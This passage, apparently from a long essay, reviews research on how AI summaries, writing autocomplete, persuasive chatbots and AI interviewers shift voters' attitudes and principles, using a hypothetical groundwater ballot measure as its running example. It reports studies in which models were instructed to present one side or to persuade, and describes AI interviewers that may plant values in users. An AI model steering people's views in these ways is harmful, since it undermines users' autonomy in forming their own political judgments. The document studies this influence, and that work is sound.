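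Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had used a programming interface for part of their work, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The researchers replied that they had compared Claude's answers from the interface with those from its website and found similar results.

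Other tests have produced very different error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections had at least one factual error. The US organisation States United found no errors when it tested ChatGPT and Google's AI in three states in 2026, according to CyberScoop. The tests covered different questions and probably counted different things as errors, so none gives a general error rate for AI answers about politics.

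In the same States United test, ChatGPT gave an incomplete list 88.9% of the time when asked who was running in a primary for governor. States United's *AI and Elections* concludes that answers remain incomplete and inconsistent even as accuracy improves. Omissions may do more harm than errors to a view that is still forming, because a voter can check a doubtful deadline but has no reason to look up a candidate they have never heard of.

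Outsiders can also try to influence what a chatbot selects. NPR reports that campaigns now write material for chatbots to find and repeat. A developer who hopes to buy groundwater rights has more money for this than the owner of a shallow well. The summary could then be biased even if the model condensed its sources faithfully.

### The same search results with opposite summaries

None of these tests shows whether the changes affect readers. The most direct evidence that they do is in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment with 2,004 American adults. Each participant saw a mock page of search results on one of four health issues: raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed 12 results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and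 four were neutral.

About a fifth of the participants saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of roughly 100 words, either at the top of the page or in the middle. GPT-4o had written it from the same results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. Since the summary added no new information, any effect had to come from selection, emphasis and position.

Participants then used six-point scales to rate the product or practice, how likely they were to use it, and a policy to restrict it, such as limits on the sale of raw milk. The next table shows how far the average answer moved towards the summary's side, compared with people who saw no summary.

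| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 (could be chance) | 0.35 |
| View on restricting it | 0.06 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

Reading a summary shifted attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the average person who read one ended up further in its direction than roughly 60% of those who didn't. The two summaries moved people in opposite directions, so people shown the same 12 results ended up nearly 0.8 points apart depending on which summary they read.

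Views on policy moved reliably only after a summary of harms, but the difference between the effects of the harms and benefits summaries could be due to chance (p = 0.097). The result may also depend on the policies tested, which were all restrictions. A list of harms is an obvious reason to restrict something, while a list of benefits may not settle whether a restriction is needed.

Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle had a small additional effect on attitudes and no clear effect on intentions or policy views. So placement mattered less than whether the summary appeared at all and which side it favored.

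### Who is easiest to influence

As one would expect, Xu and colleagues found that summaries of benefits moved attitudes and intentions more among people who said they were less familiar with the issue. But summaries of harms had similar effects however familiar people said they were. This measure of familiarity is rough because participants rated themselves after seeing the page, and a clear summary may have made some of them feel better informed than they had been.

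A more recent experiment, *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), tested attitudes toward ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. Many people haven't thought about this policy. Participants received AI search results biased for or against it, in either a neutral or a flattering tone. The bias strongly affected their attitudes, and the flattery had a smaller effect. Both effects were weaker among people who had come across ranked-choice voting before. The groundwater resident had never heard of her measure, so she would not have had this protection.

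The two experiments had conflicting results on trust in AI. Xu and colleagues found that people who generally trusted AI moved further towards the summary on several measures. In the experiment on ranked-choice voting, people who trusted AI were less affected by the bias, while those inclined to assume that machines are objective or accurate were more affected. Perhaps some people trust AI because they have used it enough to know its limits, but neither experiment tested this.

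Xu and colleagues also timed how long people spent on the page and found no significant difference between those with and without a summary. They took this as evidence that extra attention to the topic didn't cause the effect. It may also mean that people who had 100 more words to read made up the time by skimming the results. If so, the summary partly replaced its sources, which could lead people to settle on a view early.

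The experiment probably overstates the effect of an ordinary summary, because GPT-4o was told to present one side, whereas the resident's summary included half a sentence about the wells. Participants also couldn't click on the results or choose what to search for. They answered straight afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how long the changes last.

### Suggestions inside a person's own sentences

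AI can also influence a view while the person is writing it down. In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues published *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

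In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. One group wrote without help. A second group used software that the researchers had set to favour testing. It suggested how to continue in phrases of about 24 words, which people could accept by pressing a key. A third group read the software's arguments as a list before writing on their own.

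Afterwards, people who had used the software were nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who had written without help. According to Dolan, this happened even among the 30% or so who hadn't accepted any suggestions. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the change. An ordinary AI summary is more like the list, which suggests it would influence people less than autocomplete does.

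In the second experiment, researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, people who received biased suggestions moved towards the position the software favoured, while people who wrote alone did not. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of those who received biased suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the software had influenced them. This is consistent with Nisbett and Wilson's finding that people often can't tell what has affected a judgment.

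Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the cause. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it, much as participants in the choice blindness experiments seem to have done with answers they never gave. The suggestions may also have brought one side's arguments to mind just before the survey. On Zaller and Feldman's account, this would affect even someone who rejected every suggestion, and the effect would fade once other considerations came to mind. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects, so they couldn't check whether it fades.

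### When warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the software was biased. Neither warning reduced the change in attitudes, although the researchers had expected a warning to protect people.

Six months later, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reported the opposite result for conversations. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and gave their opinion before and after. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade people and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48%. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made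 no clear difference.

Orchinik and Rand put the warning's average benefit at about 2 points on a 100-point scale, so the 48% reduction was small in absolute terms. But the 48% may understate the protection, because the chatbot usually argued against a person's first answer, and people who give a high or low answer often give a more moderate one the next time anyway. A warning can't prevent that shift, so it probably prevented more than 48% of the change that the chatbot caused.

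The difference between the tasks may explain why only one set of warnings worked. In a conversation, people can see which arguments come from the chatbot. If they have been told to expect persuasion, they can look for the side it left out, object, or discount what it says. Autocomplete suggests phrases for a person's own essay while they are busy working out what to write. By the time they take the survey, they may remember an essay they wrote rather than an argument they heard, and a warning given after the essay is too late to change what they wrote.

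The experiments also used different models, different topics and differently worded warnings, and nobody has tried the same warning in both tasks. An AI summary has something in common with each task. The reader knows that someone else wrote it, but it has no stated side, and a person without a settled view has no position for it to contradict. A warning might lead the resident to wonder what was missing from her summary, but it wouldn't tell her how far the wells might drop.

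### Accepting a wrong answer

The experiments so far involved opinions, where it is hard to say whether someone should have changed their mind. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles with a correct answer. It introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer as one's own without checking it. This differs from offloading, where a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the result, as when using a calculator.

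The puzzles each had a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a pump and a hose cost $110 together, and the pump costs $100 more than the hose, how much is the hose? Many people first think of $10, but the answer is $5. Across three experiments, 1,372 people each tried seven such puzzles, most of them with an optional chatbot on the screen. The researchers had set the chatbot, without telling participants, to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation either way.

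In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71% when its answer was right and 32% when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they received a wrong answer, they gave it as their own about 80% of the time. They were more confident overall than people without it, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

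The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the one people find tempting anyway, and people working alone got more than half of their answers wrong. The fall in correct answers from 46% to 32% is a better guide. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, about 27 correct answers were lost for every 100 times someone consulted it and got a wrong answer. That is still a large effect, but most of the people who repeated a wrong answer would probably have got the puzzle wrong by themselves.

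People could resist the AI's wrong answers when they had a reason to. In the third experiment, participants who earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20% among other participants. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept wrong answers.

Puzzles are imperfect evidence about policy views. Someone who doubts the answer to a puzzle can check it with a few seconds of arithmetic, and has no moral attachment to the result. The resident may care about property or about her neighbours, which could make her harder to sway than someone solving puzzles for a small fee. But nobody will tell her after she votes that her answer was wrong, and there may be no correct answer to whether owners' freedom matters more than wells. Shaw and Nave point out that deferring to a more reliable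 system can be sensible. That applies to predicting how far the water level will fall, but it is much less clear that it applies to judging whether the fall is acceptable.

### Voters who learned more

Several experiments with voters have had better results. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher studied 1,463 Californians shortly before the November 2024 election. Each participant answered questions about one ballot measure, on the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half used the official voter guide online, and the other half used BallotBot, a chatbot that drew its answers from the same guide.

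People with the guide and people with BallotBot did about equally well on basic questions, whose answers were near the start of the guide. On questions that required further reading, including the arguments for and against, the guide group got 76% right, while the BallotBot group got 89% right and was about 10% faster. So a chatbot can help people find details that a short summary might leave out.

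BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be sure of a wrong answer to the harder questions. This overconfidence and the share of wrong answers both fell by 14 percentage points, while average confidence barely changed. People made fewer mistakes because they had a reliable source, but they probably hadn't become better at recognising their mistakes, so the result probably doesn't contradict Shaw and Nave's finding on confidence.

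There was little sign that BallotBot led people to stop looking into a measure early. At the start, participants wrote down questions whose answers would help them decide how to vote. Later, they could look for answers but weren't paid to. BallotBot users spent about 44 seconds looking, and guide users about 25. BallotBot users were no more likely to say they had found an answer, so some of the extra time may have gone on typing and waiting. But they were more likely to look at the other two measures afterwards (12% compared with 7%).

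The gains didn't last. A week later, 1,169 of the participants took another quiz without either source, and the two groups scored the same. A language model also rated the two groups' reasons for how they planned to vote as equally good. Among people who had gone back to their source during the week, frequent users of BallotBot did better on the quiz, while frequent users of the guide wrote better reasons. They had chosen how much to use each source, so this doesn't show that reading the guide improves reasoning. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on how people voted, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

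A team at Stanford University tested a similar tool, based on nonpartisan data from the website Ballotpedia, with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that people who used the tool were more likely to say they would vote than people who used whatever source they preferred. The tool's users also felt less hostile towards the other party and chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences.

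A good voter guide should lead to a better match, but this could happen either because voters find a candidate who shares their views or because they adopt the views of a candidate they already like. Users rated the tool as accurate and unbiased, but this is weak evidence that it was, since most people in the autocomplete experiments called deliberately biased suggestions balanced. The tool's reliance on a nonpartisan source that anyone can inspect is a better reason to trust it.

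*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimates that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. The researchers then had 2,858 people rate true and false statements about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, and research two of these topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Afterwards, people believed more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, especially on the topics they had researched. The improvement was almost exactly the same with a chatbot as with a search engine.

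This held even when the researchers had instructed the chatbots to be persuasive. That is good news about accuracy, at least for short sessions with the models of the time. But a chatbot can therefore try to win someone over and still leave them better informed, so you can't tell from a test of knowledge whether it has steered them.

### Informing and steering at once

Differences in what people were doing help reconcile the favourable and unfavourable results. BallotBot users had specific questions, and the chatbot answered them from a guide that contained both sides' arguments. Xu and colleagues' participants had no question of their own and saw a summary that presented one side. BallotBot users mostly learned facts, whereas the one-sided summary changed people's attitudes without adding any facts to the page.

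Many summaries will both inform and sway the reader, because true statements can support either side. Suppose the resident reads in one summary that most of the unused water would go to farms that are short of it, and that several elderly owners could retire on the money. In another, she reads that shallow wells would drop by three metres and that deepening one costs more than many households can afford. If all this is true, she would do better on a quiz after reading either summary, but she might vote yes after the first and no after the second.

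Whether that counts as harmful steering depends partly on what she does next. If the first summary makes her curious and she asks about the wells, its one-sidedness does little harm. If she is satisfied with it, which facts she happened to see first may decide her vote. A longer summary that covered both points would reduce the risk, but someone would still have to choose which points to include, as with the booklet for a deliberative poll.

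The risk seems greatest when a person knows little about the issue, as with many ballot measures, asks a broad question and gets a single short answer that looks complete. It seems smaller when the person already has a specific question, the source covers the main objections, and the answer makes it easy to look further. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea was his. The resident might first write a single line, such as "good for farmers, but what about my aunt's well?", and then see whether the summary answered it.

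Her summary also contained more than facts. She could check its claim that idle water could go to people who need it against a hydrologist's report. But it also included a reason to care, that people should be free to sell what they own, and a hydrologist can't tell her whether she believes that.

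## How can an AI help someone find a principle they endorse?

A chatbot can ask the resident questions until she can say what she believes, though it can't tell her the answer either. Surfacing a principle means helping a person put into words a reason that their own judgments and reflection support. Researchers and companies have built several systems that try to do this. They differ in how much the AI explains, who writes the final statement of the principle, and how much of that statement was already in the questions.

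### Questions that depend on the last answer

In adaptive elicitation, software chooses each question based on the person's earlier answers, instead of asking everyone the same questions as an ordinary survey does. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version in which a language model writes the questions. GPT-4 interviewed people for five minutes in one of three ways: inventing cases for them to judge, asking yes-or-no questions, or asking open-ended questions. The topics were which online articles a person would want to read, what counts as a valid email address, and when, if ever, it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

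One participant said that stealing bread for a starving child was acceptable. GPT-4 then asked whether someone who could afford bread may steal it if the shop is closed. The participant said no, because the thief would damage the shop. The two answers suggest that need can justify theft and that harm to the owner counts against it. A good interviewer might next have asked whether a starving person may break a shop window to get bread.

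In a study of 388 participants, some were interviewed about their preferences and some wrote a paragraph about them instead. GPT-4 then used each person's transcript or paragraph to predict their verdicts on new cases. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and the interviews led to better predictions in 6 of 10 comparisons. One reason may be that people describe their own standards badly. For example, one person wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

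Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the interviews had changed people's preferences. They compared the verdicts of people who had talked to GPT-4 with those of people who had written a paragraph, and saw no shift. But each method had only 20 to 30 people per topic, and changes in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

These interviews were meant to inform the software, so the person could finish one without understanding their own view any better. Much of the later work has the same aim. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), an algorithm chooses which comparisons to show each person, estimates how much weight they give to different considerations, and checks the estimate against ten more random comparisons. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models how many questions are worth asking, given that each one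 takes effort to answer but brings the result closer to what the user wants. It assumes the user already wants something definite. *AcCoRD* (2026) drops part of that assumption by testing AI shopping assistants on simulated customers, some of whom ask for a product that isn't available and have to settle for another.

### People who can't answer yet

Questions don't help much if the person knows too little to answer them. A first-time hiker may have no view on how deep the tread of her boots should be, because she doesn't know that it affects where she can walk safely. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) sort the features of a product by what a buyer needs before she can have a preference. A question is enough to learn her preference on price, but she may have to see examples to know which neckline she likes, and she may need an explanation to choose between two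 unfamiliar fabrics.

They tried this with 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. Participants stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. Any written preference counted, though, so some of these answers may have been made up on the spot.

Saracay and colleagues built the CoShop benchmark from this idea to test whether AI agents give people the help they need. Each simulated shopper has a target item that a real person bought or rated highly, but starts out aware of only a few of the features that matter. The agent talks with the shopper for up to five turns, then searches a catalogue and recommends five items, and the shopper picks one.

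The researchers tested five models on clothes, films and books. No model led shoppers to the right item more than 56% of the time in any catalogue. The models were good at searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94% when it received a full list of preferences at the start, but only 28% when it had to learn them through conversation.

The five models asked many questions and showed examples, but the median number of explanations was zero for each. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini's descriptions of items with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

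All five models now have newer versions, and these may explain more to users. A greater limitation for policy questions is that CoShop's shoppers have a fixed target, so learning more can only bring them closer to it. The groundwater resident has no such target, so what an AI explains first could affect which view she reaches. But she still needs to know that her aunt and the farmer draw on the same aquifer before anyone asks her to weigh their interests.

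### Values cards and the moral graph

Moral graph elicitation gives the person a written result to check. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes it as a way to collect values for training chatbots, but the method starts with an interview of one person. The participant picks a difficult request a chatbot might receive, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and says what the chatbot should take into account.

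Many people begin with a slogan or a rule. GPT-4 usually asks what they pay attention to when they make such choices themselves. It can also ask what good thing the rule protects, when they have lived by it, or what someone they admire would notice in the same situation.

GPT-4 then has to separate what matters to the person from what is merely useful. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want a place that is open and suits an intimate conversation. Only the wish for intimacy reveals something she values. GPT-4 uses the answers to write a values card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant edits the card until satisfied. A card is more specific than a word such as "honesty", which could mean admitting how weak the evidence is or speaking from the heart when that feels risky.

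Participants also compare cards. GPT-4 writes a story about an imaginary person who used to follow one card and now follows another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If most say yes, the software links the two cards. These links form the moral graph. The ranking of cards counts indirect support, so if people think card B is wiser than A, and C wiser than B, C gains from both judgments.

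In a trial with 500 Americans, the process typically took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their card was placed fairly in the graph. The process also scored higher on such questions than one in which people voted on each other's short comments. Participants who had started with a slogan were as likely as anyone else to say the final values expressed what they cared about.

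GPT-4 may have found what those people cared about behind the slogan. But they may also have accepted a well-written card because it sounded like something a good person would believe, much as people in the choice blindness experiments accepted answers they had never given. They could edit the card, which gives some protection, but GPT-4 still wrote the first draft. The comparisons raise a similar doubt, because the researchers had GPT-4 write each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people and suggest using real accounts of how someone's values changed.

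Klingefjord writes in *Wise AI* that the Meaning Alignment Institute, where they developed the method, then raised $5,550 to generate training data for a model. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the method part of a larger programme for aligning both institutions and AI with people's values. Meaning Labs' *Our Tech* describes an interviewer that double-checks that it isn't "incepting values in people's minds". That is the right worry, but an AI might not recognise that it had planted a value.

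### From Tokyo to Ota City

In *People Don't Know What They Want*, Shutaro Aoyama (2026) describes how he came to build an AI interviewer. In the summer of 2024, without such a tool, he helped collect 30,000 opinions on urban policy in Tokyo. Typical ones were "Lower taxes" and "School lunches should be better". He concluded that a million more wouldn't have helped, because opinions like these were too vague to negotiate with.

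He then worked on technology for Team Mirai, a new Japanese party that later won 11 seats in the February 2026 election. Citizens could open a chat about any part of its manifesto. The AI explained the party's position, asked what was missing or wrong, and helped the person turn the answer into a specific revision. In 17 days of the 2025 upper house campaign, people submitted 9,688 proposals this way. The party adopted 346 of them, or just under 4%, including public funding to vaccinate men against HPV.

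Aoyama still found the submissions too imprecise. The adoption rate doesn't prove him right, since a party can reject a clear proposal it disagrees with. He came to think that many people had a feeling about an issue but had not yet turned it into a position.

He saw the same thing at his own company, Plural Reality, where the founders argued for most of a week about the design of a dashboard. Each then spent ten minutes alone answering questions from the company's software. They found that they agreed on almost everything except whether clarity or efficiency should win when the two conflict, and they settled that in twenty minutes.

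The tool's public test took place in Ota City, a shrinking manufacturing town north of Tokyo, where the city government brought together twenty residents to discuss childcare support. School lunches, nappies and children's medical care were already free, so residents had to think about priorities as well as what they wanted more of. Before the meeting, each resident answered about fifteen prompts on a phone, alternating between yes-or-no questions and open ones that the AI based on earlier answers.

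In Aoyama's example, a resident supports free school lunches but worries about their quality. The AI asks whether she would rather keep them free as they are or pay a little for better food. It then suggests that she is less concerned about cost than about whether making lunches free has affected their quality, and asks if that is right. By the end, she suspects that quality has fallen but isn't sure whether this is a fact or an impression, and she would consider sharing the cost if quality has fallen.

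At the meeting, the facilitator showed everyone the combined answers, which made it easier for people to start talking. When a woman later said firmly that the lunches had got worse, the facilitator asked whether that was a fact or an impression, and after a pause she said it was an impression. The group finished with three concrete proposals that took trade-offs into account.

In an earlier version of the tool, the AI would tell people what they meant after a short exchange and offer a draft proposal. Users loved it, but the team came to believe that the AI was replacing people's framing with its own. Aoyama calls this "ventriloquism with good UX". The AI may now ask questions, repeat a person's view back to them and test it, but the person has to write the final position. Aoyama accepts that this takes more effort and thinks the effort helps keep the final position the person's own. The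 team also designed the prompts and question rules so that outsiders can inspect them.

Aoyama acknowledges that this doesn't remove the AI's influence. He writes that the system didn't supply the resident's view on lunches, but both the small payment and the possible link between free provision and quality came from its questions. Another interviewer might have asked whether the town should stop paying for nappies and spend the money on food. The resident could then have reached an equally sincere position that had nothing to do with parents paying for lunch.

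Aoyama founded the company that builds the tool, and his evidence is a case report that doesn't compare the Ota City meeting with a similar one held without the AI. The facilitator, whom he describes as one of the most skilled he has met, asked the question that changed the discussion.

### Opponents and points of view

People can also find out what they think by arguing with someone who disagrees. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype that provides an opponent. The user picks a divisive topic, such as immigration or abortion, and narrows it to something concrete. An AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for her to confirm or correct.

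Another agent uses the summary to write a profile of someone who rejects her view, including that person's values and what they would never give up. A third agent argues as that person, asks her to clarify her reasons, and tries to work out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about what matters most. Afterwards, the software shows her where the two sides agreed and differed, and how far she acknowledged uncertainty. Writing the profile before the argument makes the third agent less likely to drift into sycophantic agreement with her.

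For the groundwater resident, the opponent might be a farmer who thinks of his unused water right as his pension. She would have to explain why her aunt's well should limit what he can do with that right, and she might realize she had never considered his situation.

Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and discussed its risks, including that users might gradually adopt the AI's wording for their beliefs. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues think this is most likely when the AI summarises a user's position, and that the confirmation step only partly guards against it. They haven't yet tested whether the tool clarifies anyone's values, and they warn that an argument can also harden a view or turn into a contest. In the experiment reported in *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people argued against an AI, and the effects on attitudes between political groups depended on which side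 people argued and how much time had passed.

CivicChats, a chatbot from academics at the University of Chicago and the Australian National University, covers ballot measures like the resident's. According to *CivicChats*, a voter can ask factual questions, have the AI argue against her position, or choose a reflective mode, in which the AI asks which values are behind her reaction, what her position depends on and what would change her mind. She can record her position as yes, no or undecided and update it as she goes, which at least leaves a record of what she thought before the AI challenged her. *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*, from the UChicago Data Science Institute, reports that a study is comparing the three modes with alternatives that don't use a chatbot.

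*AI-Voyager* (Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) helps people read laws and bills about AI. Users can ask about a bill through five "lenses", such as Civilian, Policymaker or Philosopher. Every lens draws on the same text, and the answers link to the passages they are based on. In a study, 24 people aged 18 to 24 each explored two bills, one with the lenses and one without. They read each bill for three minutes, questioned the AI for nine, and then explained aloud, with the AI hidden, what the bill did and what they would change.

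Most of their suggestions were about how a bill would work in practice, such as who would enforce it or which chatbots would need a licence. Most participants preferred having the lenses because they covered more ground in less time, but one said that going without them "allowed me as a human to think a little bit more". Participants treated the links as a sign that the answers were reliable and rarely used them to check.

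The AI's suggested questions also affected what people came to care about. One participant followed a suggestion about a rule on keeping data for 60 days, noticed that the bill didn't say what happened afterwards, and later proposed clarifying this. The point was useful and the participant had reasoned it out, but it might never have come up if the AI had suggested a different question.

An AI can help keep a person's view separate from its own by asking for the person's view first. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) built a voice interviewer that spends 45 minutes asking about a person's life and then their views on policies such as the minimum wage. A second model uses the interview to predict how much the person would support a particular proposal. The person votes and gives a reason before seeing the prediction, and can then dispute it. In an experiment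 with 181 people, seeing other participants' positions and experiences increased trust and made decisions seem more legitimate, even though the decisions went against people's stated preferences.

### An interview about groundwater

The following interview is invented. It combines adaptive questions with some explanation, and the AI never drafts the resident's position.

The AI starts by asking how she feels about letting owners sell unused pumping rights. She says it feels wrong, but she isn't sure why. The AI asks what she pictures when she says that, and she describes her aunt carrying water in from the car after the farm next door drilled a deeper well. She says nobody even told her aunt the well was coming.

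The AI explains that a sale could help a farmer whose trees are dying, and that heavy pumping by the buyer could lower shallow wells nearby. It asks whether she would allow a sale that saved the farmer's orchard but dried up her aunt's well. She thinks about it and says, "I don't want his trees to die. But he'd have to pay for a deeper well."

Then the AI asks whether a cheque from the farmer would be enough. She says no, because her aunt should hear about the plan while there is still time to change it. But she doesn't think her aunt should be able to block every sale in the valley. The AI asks her to write down, in one sentence, the rule she has been using. She writes, "If your deal could dry up my well, you talk to me first and you fix what you break."

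Finally, the AI asks whether the rule would still apply if the town were the buyer and needed drinking water for 2,000 people. She says it would, since the town can afford to fix a well. She now plans to vote no unless the measure requires notice and repairs.

She started with a feeling, identified a trade-off, then wrote her own principle and tested it on a new case. Testing a principle this way is a small part of reflective equilibrium. But at four points, a different reasonable question could have led her to a different conclusion.

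| What the AI asked | What it could have asked | Where that might have led |
|---|---|---|
| What do you picture when you say it feels wrong? | What should happen to water that nobody uses? | Water should go to whoever needs it most |
| Would you save the orchard if your aunt lost her well? | What if your aunt owned the unused right and needed money to retire? | People should be free to sell what they own |
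| Would a cheque be enough? | Who should pay, the buyer or the seller? | Whoever profits should cover the damage, with no duty to consult |
| What if the town needed the water? | What if the well belonged to a holiday home that stood empty? | Only people who depend on their wells deserve protection |

She could sincerely give any of these answers and write it in her own words, so an AI can steer an interview without recommending anything. Whether sincerity and her own wording are enough to make the principle hers is a separate question.

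An experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) suggests that this happens with ordinary chatbots. The researchers asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. For one dilemma, some participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had told to support the person's reasoning without promoting values or recommending a decision. The other participants read a fixed list of considerations generated by the same three models.

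Participants then filled in a questionnaire about their values. Those who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal concerns, especially achievement and power, and less to social ones than those who had read the list. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI. But someone who writes down a principle at the end of an interview does so when the effect is strongest. The written advice of participants who had talked to a chatbot also retained words and ideas from their conversations.

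Waiting a day before writing the final sentence might therefore help. It might also help to present suggested questions as options and leave room for the user's own, as Gaikwad and colleagues advise based on their study. Before the resident finished, the AI could show her the four questions it hadn't asked and let her choose one. She might pick the one in which her aunt owns the unused right, and find that her sentence needs another clause.

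## How does finding a person's principle differ from supplying one?

Suppose the resident's conversation with a chatbot about the groundwater measure could go two ways. In the first, the AI explains that a buyer's pumping could lower shallow wells nearby, then asks her to judge three sales. In one, a farmer sells an unused water right to an orchard so far from any other well that nobody would notice the pumping. She sees nothing wrong with it. In another, a developer buys a right next door to the resident's aunt, whose well may run dry. The resident says this would be wrong unless someone asked her aunt first. In the last, a farmer sells his water and stops farming, and the feed shop in town loses its best customer. She is sorry for the shop owner but doesn't think he should be able to interfere. The AI asks why she would protect her aunt and not the shop owner. After a few false starts,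 she writes, "People whose wells could run dry should have a say in the sale."

In the second version, the AI gives her the same facts about wells. It then tells her that, on one reasonable view, people whose wells could run dry should have a say in the sale, and asks whether that is what she thinks. She says it is.

Both conversations end with the same sentence. Suppose she is equally sure of it each time and plans to vote no because the measure gives well owners no say. Anyone who saw only her final answer couldn't tell which conversation she had. Aoyama's rule that people must write their own final position would separate the two cases, but the voter could satisfy it by rewording the AI's sentence.

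The AI helped to find a principle in the first conversation but supplied one in the second, and she accepted the supplied one without working it out or testing it. The difference can't just be who said the words first, because people learn most of their principles from parents, teachers and friends. If she had heard the same sentence at school and relied on it for thirty years, it would be hers by now.

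### What endorsement leaves out

Endorsing a sentence can involve more than agreeing with it. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. One addict craves a drug but wishes the craving didn't move him, while another is glad to have it. Only the second identifies with the desire he acts on. By analogy, the resident fully endorses her sentence if she wants it to guide her vote. This excludes a voter who notices she keeps repeating a campaign slogan and wishes she would stop. But the resident could want the sentence to guide her vote after either conversation.

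The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is only one more desire, and asked why it should have special authority. Frankfurt answered that the questions stop once a person commits herself without reservation. He thought it made no difference how she came to do so.

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) gives a well-known counterexample. Ann is a philosopher who works long hours because of values she has developed over many years. Her colleague Beth prefers a more relaxed life, until their dean hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. In the morning, Beth endorses her new devotion to work as fully as Ann endorses hers. Mele argues that only Ann is autonomous in this respect, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and control what she cares about.

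Nobody bypasses the resident's judgment in this way, since she is free to reject the sentence she reads. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) has a test that fits her case better. Christman asks whether a person would have resisted the way she came to have a desire if she had paid attention to the process and nothing had interfered with her ability to reflect. If the resident reread the second conversation, she might be content that the AI had saved her some time. But if she learned that opponents of the measure had paid for the chatbot to offer everyone that sentence, she might well feel used.

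Christman's test therefore helps explain what is wrong with the rigged chatbot. An honest chatbot that openly suggests a principle would pass the test even if the resident never thought about the principle again, because autonomy in Christman's sense doesn't require her to have checked the principle against her other judgments.

### Suggesting a principle without manipulating

*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) says that manipulation gets a person to do something she wasn't initially inclined to do. Honest persuasion does that too, so philosophers disagree about what else manipulation involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. One version of the first defines it as influence that people don't notice and couldn't easily notice.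 A suggestion that the resident can read on the screen isn't hidden, although the AI's reason for choosing it might be. This account also doesn't easily cover nagging and guilt trips, which are manipulative but hard to miss.

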